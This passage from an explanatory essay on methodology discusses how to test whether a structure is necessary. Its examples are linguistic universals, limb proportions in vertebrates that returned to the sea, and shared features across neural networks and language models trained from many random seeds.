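Nearly half of the apparent successes disappeared when the researchers accounted for relatedness between languages. The result depends somewhat on the method, since 67 of the 89 universals kept their support when the researchers used simple labels for language families instead of a family tree.

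The pass rate varied by type of claim. Of the 30 claims that a rarer feature implies a more common one, such as the claim that a language with a special form for two of something also has a plural, 24 passed both tests. Only 8 of the 72 claims linking word order to another part of grammar passed. Linguists chose which patterns to propose, so the overall pass rate of 31 per cent describes this archive, not grammar in general. The 60 claims that passed are also tendencies that allow exceptions, so they are not examples of structural necessity.

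In the 1960s and 1970s, linguists proposed many of the best-supported universals from small samples dominated by European and Asian languages. Verkerk and colleagues found that neither the size nor the geographical bias of the original sample predicted which universals survived testing. Researchers can still get good hypotheses from a biased list, though they shouldn't use it to test them.

### Vertebrates that returned to the sea

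The return of land vertebrates to the sea is a good worked example because it has happened many times. *Ecophysiological steps of marine adaptation in extant and extinct non-avian tetrapods*, by Motani and Vermeij, reviews the habits and skeletons of marine reptiles and mammals. In every living species that has limbs, feeds only at sea and hardly travels on land, the humerus (the upper bone of the front limb) is longer than the femur (the upper bone of the hind limb). Motani and Vermeij link these proportions to a forward shift in the animal's weight, which lets it rest level in the water. We can ask whether life in the open sea requires these proportions.

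We should define the task without referring to limbs. In *Land to sea transitions in vertebrates*, Vermeij and Motani (2018) used this kind of definition for a broader question. They counted an animal as marine if it ate mostly marine organisms and swam, dived or waded in salt water, and found 69 colonisations by reptiles, birds and mammals, including extinct ones. For life in the open sea, we need the narrower condition that the animal gets all its food at sea and hardly travels on land.

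#### Listing the cases

Excluding birds, Motani and Vermeij list 31 colonisations of the sea by lineages with living members, covering 249 species. Most of these animals still depend on land, including crocodiles, several otters and an island population of Japanese macaques that eats limpets and stranded fish. These lineages belong in the record because they started to use the sea, but they are not exceptions to the limb rule, since they don't do the task it covers.

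Five lineages with limbs do the task, and all five follow the rule: whales and dolphins, sea cows, seals and their relatives, the sea otter, and sea turtles. At least two lineages of snakes, the true sea snakes and a file snake, also do the task. They belong in the sample even though an animal without limbs can't have a long humerus. Leaving them out for that reason would make limbs part of the definition of the task and exclude the clearest divergent cases among living animals.

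Motani and Vermeij had stronger reasons for leaving out birds. Many birds reached the sea from the air instead of the land, and their weight had already moved forward as an adaptation to flight. A seabird with this balance may have inherited it from its ancestors. Speed and Arbuckle warn that several measures of convergence can't distinguish this kind of inheritance from independent evolution, so biologists should always reconstruct the ancestors' traits as well.

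#### Counting entries on a family tree

Biologists count entries by marking the marine species on an evolutionary tree and finding the branches where the way of life changed. All whales inherited it from one marine ancestor, so they count as one entry. Seals and sea otters are both carnivorans, but their most recent shared ancestor lived on land, so they count as two. *Dollo meets Bergmann* classified 5,635 mammal species this way. It found 186 that were at least partly aquatic, but the fully aquatic ones belonged to only four lineages, the same groups as in Motani and Vermeij's list.

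The count is often less certain than this. *Convergent Adaptation of True Crabs* infers seven moves out of the sea from the main branches of the crab tree, 16 after allowing for variation within families, and at least 17 after including a fossil. *Evolutionary structure and timing of major habitat shifts in Crocodylomorpha* finds at least three moves from land to water in the crocodile line, and a fourth if one puzzling fossil animal lived in fresh water.

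Biologists can carry this uncertainty into the final rate by using many trees instead of choosing one. *Fossils indicate marine dispersal in osteoglossid fishes* took 1,000 plausible trees, simulated ten histories on each, and counted the moves between fresh water and the sea in each history. A study of limb proportions could calculate the share of entries that follow the rule in each simulated history, then report how much that share varies across histories.

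#### Giving each entry the same weight

Motani and Vermeij's averages imply that the five living lineages with limbs contain about 130 species. Roughly two-thirds of these are whales and dolphins, so they would dominate a random sample of species. Treating all 130 species as independent would put the upper limit on the proportion of exceptions at about 2 per cent, whereas counting only the five lineages as independent raises it to 45 per cent.

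Researchers should give each entry a total weight of one, divided equally among the species measured. If they have measured 80 whale species and the sea otter, each whale species gets a weight of 1/80 and the sea otter gets a weight of 1. They should also choose species at random within each lineage, because museums have more specimens of some species than of others.

The same principle can be applied to genomes. *Convergent genome evolution shaped the emergence of terrestrial animals* compared 154 genomes from 21 major animal groups and organised the comparison around 11 separate moves onto land. Animals that live partly on land had evolved similar biological functions, while those that live fully on land had followed different paths. A collection of striking resemblances would probably have included only the first result.

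#### Scoring the bones

Comparing marine animals by eye can be misleading, as *Trophic convergence drives morphological convergence in marine tetrapods* warns. A ratio of two bone lengths, such as femur to humerus, is more objective but still leaves room for judgement. In one skeleton of a desmostylian, an extinct plant-eating mammal, the two bones measure 456 and 453 millimetres. In the early whale *Andrewsiphius*, the femur is longer according to published measurements, one of them an estimate, but the humerus looks slightly longer in a photograph. Someone who knows the hypothesis could easily settle such cases in its favour. The rule should therefore specify in advance how large a difference counts and which kind of evidence takes priority.

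#### Adding extinct animals

Motani and Vermeij identify four further extinct groups with members that no longer needed land even to warm up: the ichthyosaurs and their relatives, the plesiosaurs and their relatives, the mosasaurs, and the thalattosuchians (crocodile relatives).

The most marine thalattosuchians, the metriorhynchids, clearly break the rule. They had tail fins and short, stiff front limbs, but the femur was more than three times as long as the humerus. Motani and Vermeij suggest that the large hind legs may have helped them to come ashore and bury eggs. Whales don't have to do this, but sea turtles do and still follow the rule. Among mosasaurs, the humerus was longer in at least three genera and the femur in a fourth. If these four genera are weighted equally, mosasaurs count as 0.75 of an entry in favour of the rule.

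Suppose that blind scoring found that the other two extinct groups follow the rule. The results would then be:

| Lineages included | Lineages that follow the rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Living, with limbs | 5 of 5 | 100 per cent |
| All living | 5 of 7 | 71 per cent |
| Living plus four extinct groups | 7.75 of 11 | 70 per cent |

The 95 per cent range is wide, at about 29 to 96 per cent for all living lineages and 39 to 94 per cent with the extinct groups included. Even this small sample shows that the proportions aren't necessary, because snakes and metriorhynchids managed without them. But it can't show much beyond the proportions being fairly common.

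#### What extinction removes

Motani and Vermeij class five more extinct groups as advanced swimmers, but they inferred the habits of several from limb proportions. That was reasonable for their purpose of working out how fossil animals lived. Using those groups to test the limb rule, however, would be circular.

The same method can exclude divergent cases. *Pleurosaurus ginsburgi*, a marine relative of the tuatara, had tiny front limbs and large hind limbs, much like a metriorhynchid. Motani and Vermeij think it may have been more aquatic than its relatives, but they put its family in a less marine category because the femur is longer than the humerus. A fair test would need evidence that doesn't depend on the limbs, such as stomach contents, the shape of the tail or the kind of rock that contained the fossil.

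Motani and Vermeij conclude that intermediate forms tend to die out without leaving living descendants or fossils. Lineages that fully adapt to the sea also tend to last longer than others, sometimes for more than 100 million years, so they are more likely to be alive today or to appear in the fossil record. If the limb proportions helped lineages to last, both living and fossil samples would exaggerate how often new marine lineages evolved them.

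A sample of living animals can miss entire body designs. *Rapid neck elongation in Sauropterygia* notes that the long-necked plesiosaurs and their relatives have no living counterpart, despite their success in the age of the dinosaurs. Researchers can report the rate with and without fossils, as in the table, and use worst-case bounds for entries with missing bones, but they can't estimate how many entries left no trace.

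### Drawing a sample of networks

Researchers can't list every possible network, but they can describe a distribution and draw from it. Suppose the claim is that networks need curve detectors to recognise images well. A study might use the following distribution:

| Choice | Rule for each run |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Equal chances of a convolutional network, a transformer and a third design unlike either |
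| Data | One of five collections of photographs with no images in common |
| Optimiser | One of three standard training methods, with its settings drawn from a workable range |
| Size | Between 5 million and 100 million weights, with small and large sizes equally likely on a logarithmic scale |
| Seed | A new one for every run |
| Performance | At least 70 per cent of new photographs named correctly |

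These values are only examples, but the researchers should publish the ones they choose before training begins. They should also publish the result of every run, because the dispute over grid cells showed how much the overall rate depends on the mixture of settings. Readers who think transformers deserve more weight can then recalculate the rate.

If the budget allows 60 runs, drawing 60 different combinations of settings is better than training ten seeds of each of six combinations, because runs with the same settings are related cases. A few combinations should still have two or three seeds. Otherwise, when a network lacks curve detectors, researchers won't know whether its settings or chance caused this.

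The researchers also have to describe the task in full, since small additions can change the range of solutions. Huang and colleagues trained networks to compare two pulses separated by a delay and report which was larger. The networks' internal dynamics became more alike when the delay was longer, or when the networks also had to report the size of the difference. A rate measured for the simpler version of a task would therefore not apply to the harder one.

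#### Setting the threshold for performance

The performance threshold limits the test to networks that do the task well, which are the only ones the claim covers. The researchers should still record the networks that fail, so that readers can tell whether the threshold removed two networks or half the sample, and whether most of the failures belonged to one architecture. They can also compare the networks that pass with the failed ones and some untrained ones, to check whether curve detectors are related to good performance.

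#### Scoring the networks

To score a network, a program could show it artificial curves and straight lines at many orientations and record the responses. It might count a unit as a curve detector if the unit responds at least twice as strongly to curves at one orientation as to anything else in the test. The program should apply the same test to directions in the network's activity. It doesn't need information about the architecture or the hypothesis.

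Comparisons between whole networks need a baseline as well as a threshold. Huang and colleagues compared samples of activity from the same network to see how large a difference their measure gives when none exists. Researchers can also check whether the result depends on the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same partner, then repeated the comparison with one-to-one pairs. The two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98 per cent, so the choice of rule made little difference.

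### Collections of models with many seeds

For language models, some of the replicates already exist. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained Google's language model BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had studied BERT, mostly using the original copy. On most tests that copy scored within the range of the 25 new ones, but on one it beat all of them and on another it did worse. Small differences in training might account for these exceptions.

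van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original runs, that makes ten per size and 50 in all. Training was mostly stable, and models of one size usually had similar accuracy. Yet on two sets of science questions, the models' individual answers agreed only about half as far above chance as perfect agreement would be. Equal scores can therefore conceal different behaviour.

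Two of the ten largest PolyPythias had sudden jumps in error during training and ended with unusually poor scores. Both belong in a sample of training runs, although a test of structural necessity might exclude them with a performance threshold. Two in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent.

#### What these collections can show

If all 25 MultiBERTs have a structure, the upper limit on the share of models without it is 11 per cent. If all ten PolyPythias of one size have it, the limit is 26 per cent. These limits apply only to models trained by the same procedure with a new seed. All 50 PolyPythias share a basic design and a body of text, so they count as one family in a claim about language models in general. If the correlation within that family were 0.8, all 50 would count for little more than one independent model.

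Sellam and colleagues also provide a method for calculating uncertainty, the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws new sets of seeds and test questions at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which seeds and questions happened to be available. The method is useful for average scores, but not when every model has the structure. Redrawing from 25 identical results always gives 100 per cent, so researchers need the 3 ÷ *n* limit instead.

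#### The cost of larger models

Each MultiBERTs run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. The 60 runs needed for an upper limit of 5 per cent would take about 104,000 chip-hours, and BERT is small by current standards.

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. Van der Wal and colleagues describe ten Llama-2 models, each with 7 billion weights, that another team trained on 210 billion tokens each. Training one of them would take about 12 times as much computation as training the largest PolyPythia, which has 410 million weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. That other team did not release the ten models, so other researchers can't examine them for shared structures.

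Because of these costs, many studies still train one model per setting. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did so for its main experiments and trained three seeds only for its most important setting, which used a model with 3 billion weights. The method's average benefit hardly changed between seeds, but its effect on a test of grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights and found that accuracy on many tests varied greatly between seeds, even when all the models saw the data in the same order. A single run may therefore be adequate for only some results, and researchers can't tell which without replicates.

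#### Small models as substitutes

Researchers could replicate small models and assume that large ones behave the same way. Some evidence supports this assumption. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of how linguistic information develops during training followed very similar paths at all five model sizes. Statistics from models with as few as 31 million weights also helped identify the two bad runs at 410 million.

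However, large models may agree with one another more than small ones do. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of models trained from different seeds first become more alike and then diverge. Larger models become more alike again late in training, but smaller ones do not. In the families of public models they studied, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement falls slowly with size, by about 24 to 37 per cent for each tenfold increase.

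Both studies compared predictions, and two models can make the same prediction by different methods. Still, a rate from small models might understate how often large ones share a structure. A sensible compromise is to train many small models, fewer medium ones and a few large ones, then check whether the rate changes with size. Even if all of five large models shared the structure, the upper limit on the proportion of large models without it would be 45 per cent, so the check would detect only a big change.

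### Possible systems that nobody has sampled

A claim of structural necessity covers systems that evolution and training could have produced but didn't, and even a perfect random sample leaves those out. An upper limit on how common exceptions are applies only to the distribution the sample came from. A limit estimated from networks trained in the ordinary way is a good guide to the next such network, but not to brains, life on other planets or networks trained in a new way.

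Theory can sometimes show that a feature is necessary without any sample. In the task with three switches, a network must remember which of eight combinations is current. If two combinations left it in the same internal state, it would give the same output for both, and one would be wrong. Any network that does the task perfectly must therefore have at least eight distinguishable states. This argument applies to all possible networks, including ones that nobody will ever train.

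The task requires eight distinguishable states but doesn't specify what they look like. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found eight stable fixed points in many networks, while Qian and Pehlevan trained one that stored the memories in oscillating activity instead. Fixed points are therefore the usual way to provide the eight states, but the task doesn't require them.

Similarly, any vertebrate that lives at sea has to keep its salt and water in balance, but none of the methods that Motani and Vermeij describe is necessary. Some animals drink seawater and get rid of the salt through their kidneys or special glands, some get enough water from breaking down their food, and sea snakes drink the thin layer of fresh water that collects on the sea after rain.

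In these examples, theory proves a broad requirement, while claims that a structure is necessary usually concern one particular way of meeting it. Researchers can test such a claim by searching for alternatives, as Qian and Pehlevan did when they penalised networks for resembling the standard solution. Finding one alternative refutes the claim, but a failed search is harder to interpret, because the method might be too weak to find an alternative that exists. Researchers can check this by running the method on a task with a known second solution, such as the three switches. A failure on a new task is some evidence that no alternative exists if the method found the oscillating solution in 19 of 20 attempts, but very little if it found it only once. Even a method that passes this check might miss an alternative that is harder to find.
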